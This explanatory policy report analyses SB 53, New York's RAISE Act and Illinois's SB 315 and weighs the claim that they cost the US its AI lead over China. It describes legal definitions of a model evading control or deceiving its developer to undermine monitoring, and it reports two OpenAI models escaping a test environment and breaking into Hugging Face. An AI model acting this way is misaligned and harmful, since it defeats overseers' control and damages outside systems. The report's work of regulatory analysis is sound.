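# Frontier AI transparency laws and the China-competition objection

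## What do SB 53 and the RAISE Act require, and of whom?

Frontier AI transparency laws are US state laws that require developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to a state office. California enacted the first, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed a third, similar law that also requires an audit. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that must register in New York, according to The Paypers (2026), a payments-industry news site. Critics say that such duties slow American developers while Chinese rivals are not bound by them, or that they give those rivals useful information. Both objections depend on what the laws require and which companies they cover.

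### Who the laws cover

Coverage depends on computing power and revenue. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (basic additions and multiplications). A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can be adapted to many tasks. A frontier developer is any person or company that has trained a frontier model or has begun a training run intended to exceed that threshold.

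Outsiders usually estimate the computation behind a model with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the learned numbers that make up a model, and the active ones are those that take part in processing any one token, since some designs leave most of their parameters idle at each step. A token is a fragment of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. Passing one token forward through the model costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about four more. For a model with 500 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, that gives:

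6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

This model exceeds the threshold. Training it on 30 trillion tokens instead would take 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. But the definition also counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so the smaller model would still cross the threshold if its developer used slightly more than 10^25 further operations on those stages.

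A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, an AI laboratory with little revenue of its own can still count as large if it belongs to a big technology group. A start-up that trains a model above the compute threshold but earns little is still a frontier developer, with far fewer duties.

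New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. Companies that only use, license, host or build applications on someone else's model are not frontier developers, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes. Neither threshold depends on where a company is headquartered. New York's scope clause, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state".

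California's legislators expected these numbers to become outdated and told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. They wrote in the bill's findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too. The department can only recommend changes, which the Legislature would have to enact.

### Catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents

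Nearly every duty refers back to one definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
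- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The laws exclude harm from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, harm from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Discrimination, lost jobs and defective products are covered only if they reach the scale and take the form just described.

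A critical safety incident is an event that a developer must report. There are four kinds, in identical terms in all three states:

- **Weight theft or tampering:** unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury". (Exfiltration means copying them out of the developer's systems.)
- **Realised catastrophe:** "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
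- **Loss of control:** loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury".
- **Deception of the developer:** a frontier model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" in order to undermine the developer's controls or its monitoring of the model. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

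These definitions are narrower than the term "critical safety incident" suggests. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading American model and nobody was physically harmed, the theft would not meet the weight-theft definition. A model that escaped its developer's control and damaged only computers would not count either, unless the damage exceeded $1 billion. Deception is the only one of the four kinds of incident that a developer must report before anyone has suffered harm, and only if somebody judges that the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

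SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a slightly wider definition, which covers theft of model weights if it causes injury or property loss. So the law may protect an employee who discloses a danger that the company has no duty to report.

### The duties

The heaviest obligation falls only on large frontier developers. Each must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The law fixes ten subjects:

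- the standards and industry practices the company draws on;
- the capability thresholds at which it considers that a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the mitigations it applies;
- how it reviews assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house;
- its use of outside assessors;
- its criteria for updating the framework;
- the security of unreleased weights;
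- its response to critical safety incidents;
- its internal governance;
- the risk from its own internal use of its models, including that of a model circumventing oversight.

The developer decides what its framework says on each subject. California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. It is unclear whether this difference will matter. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

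Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A developer below the revenue threshold need only give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A developer can meet the requirement with a system card, the technical document that leading laboratories already publish alongside a new model, if the card contains this information.

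"Deploy" here means making a model available to a third party. A company therefore doesn't need to produce a transparency report for a model that only its own engineers use, however capable it is, or for one that it shares with outsiders mainly for evaluation.

Every frontier developer must also report incidents, but the reports are confidential. In California, developers must report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering an incident. The report must give the date, why the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it arose from internal use of a model. If a developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. Members of the public may also file reports. The public will see only an anonymised, aggregated summary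 that Cal OES publishes annually from 2027.

A large frontier developer must send Cal OES a confidential summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies. This duty applies to assessments that exist. The obligation to have some method of assessing internal risk comes from the framework, which the company writes. New York's version is a little tighter, since the state office must agree to any schedule other than the quarterly one. New York's office may also share the summaries with other government bodies, while California's sharing clause lists incident reports and employees' reports but not internal-use summaries.

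The ban on false statements gives the published documents legal force. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their own frameworks. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

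SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a small group in most companies. Frontier developers of any size may not retaliate against these employees, or use contracts to silence them, when they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. The employees may report this to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or colleagues with the power to investigate. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief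 officers and directors every quarter.

California's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. The corresponding penalty clauses in New York and Illinois also apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that skipped its transparency report would be breaking the law but would not face the law's civil penalty.

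### How the three states differ

The definitions match almost word for word. Deadlines, paperwork and checking do not.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Office receiving reports | Cal OES | DIGIT, within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general |
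| Incident report due | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts supporting a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 72 hours from facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| Imminent risk to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Disclosure statement every two years, plus a share of the office's costs | Disclosure statement every year, plus a fee |
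| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | None | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

New York created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) to administer the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time hire only in September 2026, according to the radio station WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. DIGIT had opened its registration portal by mid-November, and on 17 November the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

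Under its enacted text, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* starts in two stages. The Act as a whole takes effect on 1 January 2027, when registration, incident reporting and whistleblower protection begin, but the framework and audit sections take effect on 1 January 2028. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the same two stages, while The Paypers reports that the whole law, audits included, starts at the beginning of 2027. The staggered dates mean that during 2027 a large developer's transparency report in Illinois must summarise assessments made under a framework that the state does not yet require. This should cause little trouble in practice, because California has required a framework since January 2026.

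The main new requirement is an annual audit. Each large frontier developer must retain an independent third party to check its compliance. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have or hire people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It gets access to the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

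The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and set out the audit's method. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that covers the framework, the transparency report, the internal-use summary and the ban on false statements. Incident reporting is in another section, outside the audit's stated subject. The auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe, so a company that faithfully followed a weak framework could pass.

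Illinois's SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, with sponsors from both parties (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

### How the laws came to take this form

All three descend from SB 1047, a stricter bill that the California Legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm". It would also have required a yearly independent audit, according to the official digest reproduced on LegiPlex, a legislative database. Newsom objected that rules aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

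Newsom then asked a group of academics and policy experts for an alternative. Their California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, recommended an approach it summed up as "trust but verify". Under this approach, developers, who know most about their own systems, can keep choosing their own safety practices, but they should disclose enough, and protect insiders and outside evaluators well enough, for others to check their claims. State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based SB 53 on that idea, and the bill's findings cite the report. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's prohibition on risky releases and its mandatory audit, so it relies more on trust than on verification. Illinois has since revived the audit requirement, including SB 1047's rule that a developer keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

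New York took a similar path in less time. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes that version as covering models that used more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing. It also covered models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Developers had to test each model before release for an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and could not deploy a model that posed such a risk. Penalties started at up to $10 million for a first violation.

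Hochul signed this version on 19 December 2025, but only after the legislature had agreed to rewrite it. Her signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), mentions published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours and a new office to receive them. Most of the replacement text, which she signed on 27 March 2026, follows California's SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that it also kept several provisions of the legislature's own bill.

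The changes to the RAISE Act lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to just over 50 and removed the $100 million cost test, which on its own widens coverage. But they also weakened the law by removing the test for unreasonable risk, the ban that depended on it and the coverage of distilled models, and by cutting the maximum fine for a first violation by 90%.

### What the laws do not contain

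None of the three final texts sets up a licensing system. The closest provision is the registration rule in New York and Illinois, under which a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists names, addresses, principal owners and contact persons, and includes nothing about the model's capabilities or safety. Under the texts, the office has no grounds to reject an accurate filing from a company that pays its assessment. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, plus the unpaid assessment.

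No official has to approve a model before release. Developers may publish the transparency report at the same time as the model, and nobody in state government has to read it first. There is no waiting period and no test that a model must pass.

The laws also contain no general ban on releasing a dangerous model, but they do prohibit a company from breaking the commitments in its own framework. Suppose a company's framework commits it to withhold any model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons until certain safeguards are in place. Releasing such a model without them would be a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million in California. The company could, however, amend the framework first and publish the amended version with its reasons up to 30 days later. A company whose framework never made that commitment could lawfully release the model under these statutes, though it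 would still have to summarise its risk assessments honestly, and the disclosure might embarrass it.

DIGIT may adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as having developers provide information after an incident or send their frameworks to the office. Developers' reporting duties under New York's law could therefore change after January 2027, though the examples in the rulemaking clause all concern information, and none would let the office stop a release. Cal OES has the much narrower power to designate federal rules that developers may follow instead of California's incident-reporting requirements.

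## What does the China-competition objection claim, and who makes it?

The short form of the objection is that the United States is in a race with China and will lose if it regulates AI developers. This version is too vague to test against SB 53 or the RAISE Act because it doesn't explain how requiring developers to publish a safety document would help a Chinese laboratory. Critics have offered four explanations: the requirements slow American developers, Chinese developers don't face an equal burden, the disclosures give Chinese rivals useful information, and state laws accumulate and lead to more burdensome ones.

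The first three fit into one sum. If the US lead is the number of months by which the best American models precede comparable Chinese ones, then:

months of lead lost = delay the duties cause American developers − delay similar duties cause Chinese developers + time the disclosures save Chinese developers

The fourth claim predicts that the first of these terms will grow. But losing some of the lead isn't yet a reason for repeal. For that, something further has to hold:

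months of lead lost × value of a month of lead > value of the laws to the public

Both values are hard to measure, and people who agree about the months can still disagree about repeal.

### What each claim has to show

The claim that the duties slow American developers depends on three premises. Compliance must divert staff, time or computing power from building models, or hold up releases. It must also require more than the companies would have spent anyway, since several of them published safety frameworks and system cards before any state required it. And the delay must be large enough to matter relative to the lead. If the lead is six to nine months, a one-week delay would use up between 2.6% and 3.8% of it. Someone who thinks the published documents are worthless could favour repeal even over a delay that short, but someone who expects them to help prevent a disaster would need a much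 longer delay to justify it.

The second claim, that the burden is unequal, matters to the lead only if the first is true and the duties delay American companies. It also assumes that American state laws don't reach Chinese developers in practice and that Beijing imposes nothing that takes up comparable time. Even if both assumptions are true, a legislature could try to bring Chinese models sold in its state under the same rules instead of repealing its law.

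A disclosure helps a rival only if it contains something the rival doesn't know and couldn't learn by using the released model. The developer must also have been unable to redact that information, and must have published it because the law required it rather than out of habit. Confidential filings raise a separate worry that somebody might steal them from a state office. Repeal would be justified only if better redaction and storage couldn't prevent the harm, since otherwise amending the law would be enough.

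The claim about accumulation combines two claims, that many light laws together make a heavy burden and that a light law makes a heavier one more likely. The evidence for the second is mixed. California and New York both ended up with weaker laws than their legislatures had first passed, but Illinois then added an annual audit. Neither claim supports repealing SB 53 in particular unless SB 53 causes the later laws. If the problem is fifty different sets of state rules, the obvious remedy is a single federal set, which could contain the same duties.

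### The advocates and their targets

David Sacks, a technology investor who had been President Trump's "AI czar", gave the best-known version in June 2026. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he said in a television interview reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. "So really, every month counts." His target was "an FDA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before a company may sell it, so his worry about months makes sense for a regulator of that kind: an approval process lasting three months would consume a third to a half of the lead he described. The state laws require no such approval. Sacks's premise about the lead, if it is right, applies to any rule that causes delay, but his warning was about licensing. (His estimate of the lead is itself in dispute. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China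 AI Race* puts the gap at two to three months.)

When Senator Ted Cruz of Texas announced a Senate hearing in May 2025, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". He was speaking about regulation in general. Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote the remark in *The AI Race Isn't Real* to dispute the thinking behind it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", set "global dominance" as the goal and called for cutting red tape. It also discouraged state regulation of AI, without singling out disclosure requirements.

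A second group of statements concerns state AI laws as a whole. In the summer of 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the House passed and the Senate removed. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a technology trade group, who called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and advertisements for it that warned against letting China "get the upper hand". That July, *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, counted more than 1,000 pending state and local measures and predicted that America would lose the race unless Congress stopped them. It mentioned the frontier-model bills in California and New York, but at the time SB 53 had not reached its final form and New York's bill still banned some releases.

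The institute's Adam Thierer made a more careful case to a House subcommittee on 18 September 2025. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025) argued that a patchwork of state policies would be "tantamount to shooting ourselves in the foot" as the race with China got under way. He asked Congress to displace state rules on frontier laboratories first, arguing that the rules' costs spill over into other states and that state officials lack technical expertise and access to classified intelligence. But he also said that Congress could consider light federal rules, and gave "new transparency requirements" as an example. So he objected to California and New York setting the rules, but left room for a federal duty much like SB 53's.

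Industry has also spent a good deal of money promoting the China argument. Most of the examples here come from *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by the AI news site Transformer. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that has helped shape American AI policy, so it isn't disinterested. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the AI race in 2025, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political committee that raised over $100 million and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".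 This funding has no bearing on whether the argument is correct. The campaigns did have different targets, though: the 2024 one attacked a bill that would have barred some releases, while the later ones were aimed at state AI laws or AI policy in general.

Critics who addressed SB 53 itself mostly raised objections other than competition with China. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reprints much of a joint letter from three trade associations, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet, which opposed the bill unless the Legislature amended it. They objected to million-dollar fines for paperwork errors, to the quarterly summaries and to the lack of a grace period for correcting mistakes. China comes up in two ways in the reprinted passages. The associations warned that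 Cal OES would have to keep the confidential summaries from "cybercriminals, foreign adversaries, or bad actors", which is the disclosure claim applied to storage. They also cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build a powerful and risky model. They concluded that the law should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, which is an argument for covering more companies.

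CCIA's comparison of the two states' bills, *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), warns of innovation moving "elsewhere" but doesn't mention China. *The Balkanization of American AI Policy*, an opinion column in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, is one of the few pieces to link SB 53 directly to China. It says the law imposes "strict safety protocols", although developers write the protocols themselves, and then repeats the accumulation claim, arguing that fifty states setting different rules would hand over leadership in AI.

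### Where the regulated companies stood

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, while it was still a bill. Anthropic (2025) wrote that the requirements would formalise what it and other leading laboratories, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already did. Contrary to the objection, it also treated competition as a reason for a legal duty. It argued that without one, laboratories might cut back their safety and disclosure work to keep up with one another, and that a common rule removes that temptation. This argument applies only to companies that the law covers, so a Chinese developer outside its reach could still put competitive pressure on the rest. Anthropic would have preferred federal rules, but said that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington acted.

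Anthropic had an interest here too, since a law modelled on its own practice requires little change from the company and binds its rivals. But Anthropic has also shown concern about China. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for tighter controls on chip exports and warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily, according to Transformer. Amodei told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that he had had "mixed feelings" about the stricter SB 1047 because its precise testing requirements might quickly have become out of date.

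OpenAI's position changed a great deal. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047 and argued that federal rules would help the United States keep its advantage over China. On 11 August 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom about California's approach to frontier models. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), is probably the clearest statement of the objection by a company that these laws cover. He wrote that Chinese companies were "unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would benefit from rules that burdened American competitors "with inconsistent standards". His argument combines the claim about unequal burdens with the claim about accumulation.

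The letter didn't name SB 53. Lehane wanted California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or had a safety agreement with a federal agency. He did not ask for an exemption from safety duties. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code, which Lehane said "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". That concession weakens the claim that the duties slow American developers. If a company must do much the same work for Europe, California adds only the requirements that differ and the work of filing in another format.

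Accounts differ on how hard OpenAI fought SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company lobbied against the bill. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* gives a milder account, in which the company didn't support the bill until after Newsom had signed it. The Assembly committee's register of opponents does not list OpenAI.

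By August 2026 OpenAI wanted the law made stricter. In July two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and California's reporting rules did not cover the break-in. In a post, OpenAI asked the state to require developers to monitor models for such conduct during training and evaluation, and described itself as a supporter of SB 53. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had sponsored the bill, found that description "a little funny", The Next Web reported. On 9 September Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and that lasting American leadership required strong safeguards.

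Critics of regulation could fairly cite OpenAI's request as evidence that light laws become stricter, though here one of the regulated companies was pushing for the change. The request also drew an objection about competition from smaller developers rather than Chinese ones. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the added costs could build a "moat" around established firms.

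Meta's and Google's positions are harder to determine. Neither company is on the committee's register. ArcaMax, a news syndicator, reported that a Meta spokesperson wouldn't say whether the company opposed any of the bills then on Newsom's desk, but complained that many state proposals were poorly crafted and would stifle innovation. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that Meta, Google and OpenAI were preparing to press Washington to block state AI rules. Google and Andreessen Horowitz also belonged to the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that registered its opposition to SB 53. Membership is weak evidence of a company's view of a particular bill, but through it a company can help fund opposition to a bill without taking a public position.

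Andreessen Horowitz had campaigned loudly against SB 1047. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that the firm and other opponents of that bill took their objections to SB 53 mostly to the office of its author, Senator Scott Wiener. They reportedly complained of needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws.

CCIA asked Governor Hochul to veto the RAISE Act in 2025, when the bill still banned risky releases. Lehane's statement of support in 2026 therefore concerns a quite different version of the bill.

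### Whether there is a race at all

All of this assumes that a month of lead is worth a great deal. Arbel and Tokson, two law professors, dispute this in an essay that Lawfare published on 19 May 2026 as a preview of a longer article. They argue that competition in AI, unlike a race, has no finish line. The United States won the space race by landing people on the Moon, but no comparable event would end the competition in AI. They say the only lasting way to "win" a military contest of this kind would be to disable the other side permanently, and that anyone who wants that should say so openly.

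They also argue that knowledge spreads too fast for a lead to last. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its models built to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about how o1 worked, but the release showed that the approach was effective, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. On this account, the leader's progress partly speeds up the follower. Racing also rewards companies for skipping precautions, and each country's spending alarms the other into spending more.

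Others have questioned the premise by pointing to China's own strategy. Transformer reported that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) and concentrates on spreading applications through industry. The heads of several Chinese AI companies do say they are pursuing artificial general intelligence, however. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, goes further and doubts that speed clearly benefits even the faster country.

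Arbel and Tokson call a lead "worth having", comparable to a lead in any other important industry, and therefore something to weigh against other goods. In the inequality above, their view lowers the value of a month but keeps it above zero. They also think that a durable lead would come from chips, data centres and electricity. If so, a few published documents would be unlikely to determine who leads.

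The best answer to them is that a short lead can matter a great deal even if the competition never ends. Fast copying keeps the lead short, but that doesn't show the lead is unimportant. OpenAI's Brockman speaks of a "defenders window", the limited time in which the newest models can help people secure critical systems before models with similar offensive abilities become widespread. On that view, each month of lead is a month for repairs, and losing one does harm.

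The answer gets stronger if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every 12 months. A rival six months behind then has a system that is weaker by a factor of 1.4. If the doubling time falls to three months, the same six-month gap makes it weaker by a factor of four. Arbel and Tokson consider self-improving AI and reply that returns usually diminish, that hardware and electricity will become the bottleneck, and that a competitor will catch up once its own systems start improving themselves. That forecast may be right, but the catching up depends on the leader slowing down. If both sides speed up equally, the gap in months never closes, and each month of it means a larger difference in capability than before.

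Even so, this answer isn't enough to justify repeal. It makes each month of the lead more valuable, but a critic still has to show that the duties shorten the lead at all. Developers are also more likely to lose control of models used internally during rapid self-improvement, and SB 53 requires large developers to address that risk in their frameworks and report on it to the state. The prospect of rapid self-improvement is therefore a reason to place more value on these disclosures as well as on the lead.

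## How much do the duties cost American developers, and could they shorten the US lead?

A legal duty slows a developer only if it adds work or makes the developer wait. Leading developers were already doing much of what SB 53 and its successors require, partly to keep their own promises and partly to comply with European law. Only the remaining duties could slow them further and shorten the US lead.

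### The work the laws add

In May 2024, around the time of a summit in Seoul, 20 leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement to write and publish safety frameworks. The European Union enacted its AI Act the following month. The Act's obligations for the most powerful models are brief and broadly worded, so a separate, voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can meet them. Developers that don't sign the Code must still meet the Act's obligations.

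CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by a Washington think tank that covers events up to June 2026, compares nine sets of rules and proposals, including the three state laws, the Code and the Seoul commitments. All nine include a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The European regime is the broadest. Its heaviest obligations start at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it covers harms that the state laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation. A developer that sells its best models in Europe should therefore already have most of the processes it needs to comply with the state laws.

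| State duty | Closest earlier commitment | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Seoul commitments; EU Code | Covering every subject the statute lists, yearly review, publishing and justifying changes within 30 days |
| Transparency report | System cards; risk assessments under the EU Code | Checking that each card contains the required items |
| Incident reports | EU Code, with deadlines of 2 to 15 days | Separate state filings, with a 72-hour deadline in New York |
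| Internal-use risk summary | Developers' own risk assessments | A confidential filing, normally every quarter, in each state |
| Whistleblower channel (California) | EU whistleblowing directive | An anonymous channel, monthly updates, quarterly briefings for directors |
| Registration (New York, Illinois) | None | A short form, renewals and a payment |
| Audit (Illinois, from 2028) | Outside evaluation of some models under the EU Code | A yearly check of the company's compliance |

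Most of the new work is filing, checking and record-keeping, and it accumulates. According to National Law Review's November 2026 compliance guide, *New York RAISE Act*, a large developer in New York must renew its disclosure statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes owner or the reported facts change materially. It must also file each internal-use summary within 30 days of the end of the quarter and keep, for five years, unredacted versions of what it publishes.

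Lawyers who advise AI companies expect complying with a second state's law to cost much less than complying with the first. In *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, a Cybersecurity Law Report article written while New York's amendments were still a proposal, Michael Atleson of the law firm DLA Piper said a company complying with California's SB 53 should be "most of the way there" in New York. The article calls the framework probably the most imposing obligation, and Atleson warned that a company can't "mash something together" a week before the deadline. Another lawyer, Marian Waldmann Agarwal, said companies usually build a common baseline that meets about 90% of their obligations under all the laws, then add what each jurisdiction requires.

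State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, drew a similar conclusion from Europe. In *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (2025), they pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had chosen to follow the EU Code. They were defending the stricter bill of June 2025, so their argument is stronger for the law New York enacted. However, it shows only that the duties are feasible, and they could still be expensive.

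Subtracting everything that companies had promised to do could also understate the law's cost, because some may not have done it. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. A developer that signed the Seoul commitments and then did little will find SB 53 more expensive than one that kept its word. That extra work counts as a cost when measuring the law's effect on the US lead, even if making companies do it is the law's purpose.

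### Estimates in dollars and hours

Published estimates of the cost are scarce, and those discussed here do not come from a developer's accounts.

*SB 53* (2025), a briefing for senators by California's Office of Senate Floor Analyses, reports that the state's Department of Justice expected the bill to cost it about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year afterwards, for eight staff and outside consultants. These estimates seem to be based on an earlier draft of the bill, under which the attorney general rather than Cal OES would have received incident reports. They are also a poor guide to developers' costs, since reading a risk assessment takes much less work than producing one.

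The same briefing reprints a letter from the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, that called the requirements on large companies "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". The passage gives no figure in hours or dollars. The letter also said that smaller companies would bear no burden. That isn't quite true of the final law, which places a few duties on small frontier developers.

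Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked several leading language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier company would need to comply (*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, 2025). The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At about 2,080 working hours a year, the first-year work would take about half to one and a third full-time employees.

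That estimate probably overstates the work under New York's final text, because it is based on the June 2025 bill, which included audits and a ban on unreasonably risky releases. But it may understate the work across states, because it covers only New York, and Illinois has since added an audit requirement. The method is also weak, because a language model has no access to a company's compliance records and can only produce a plausible number.

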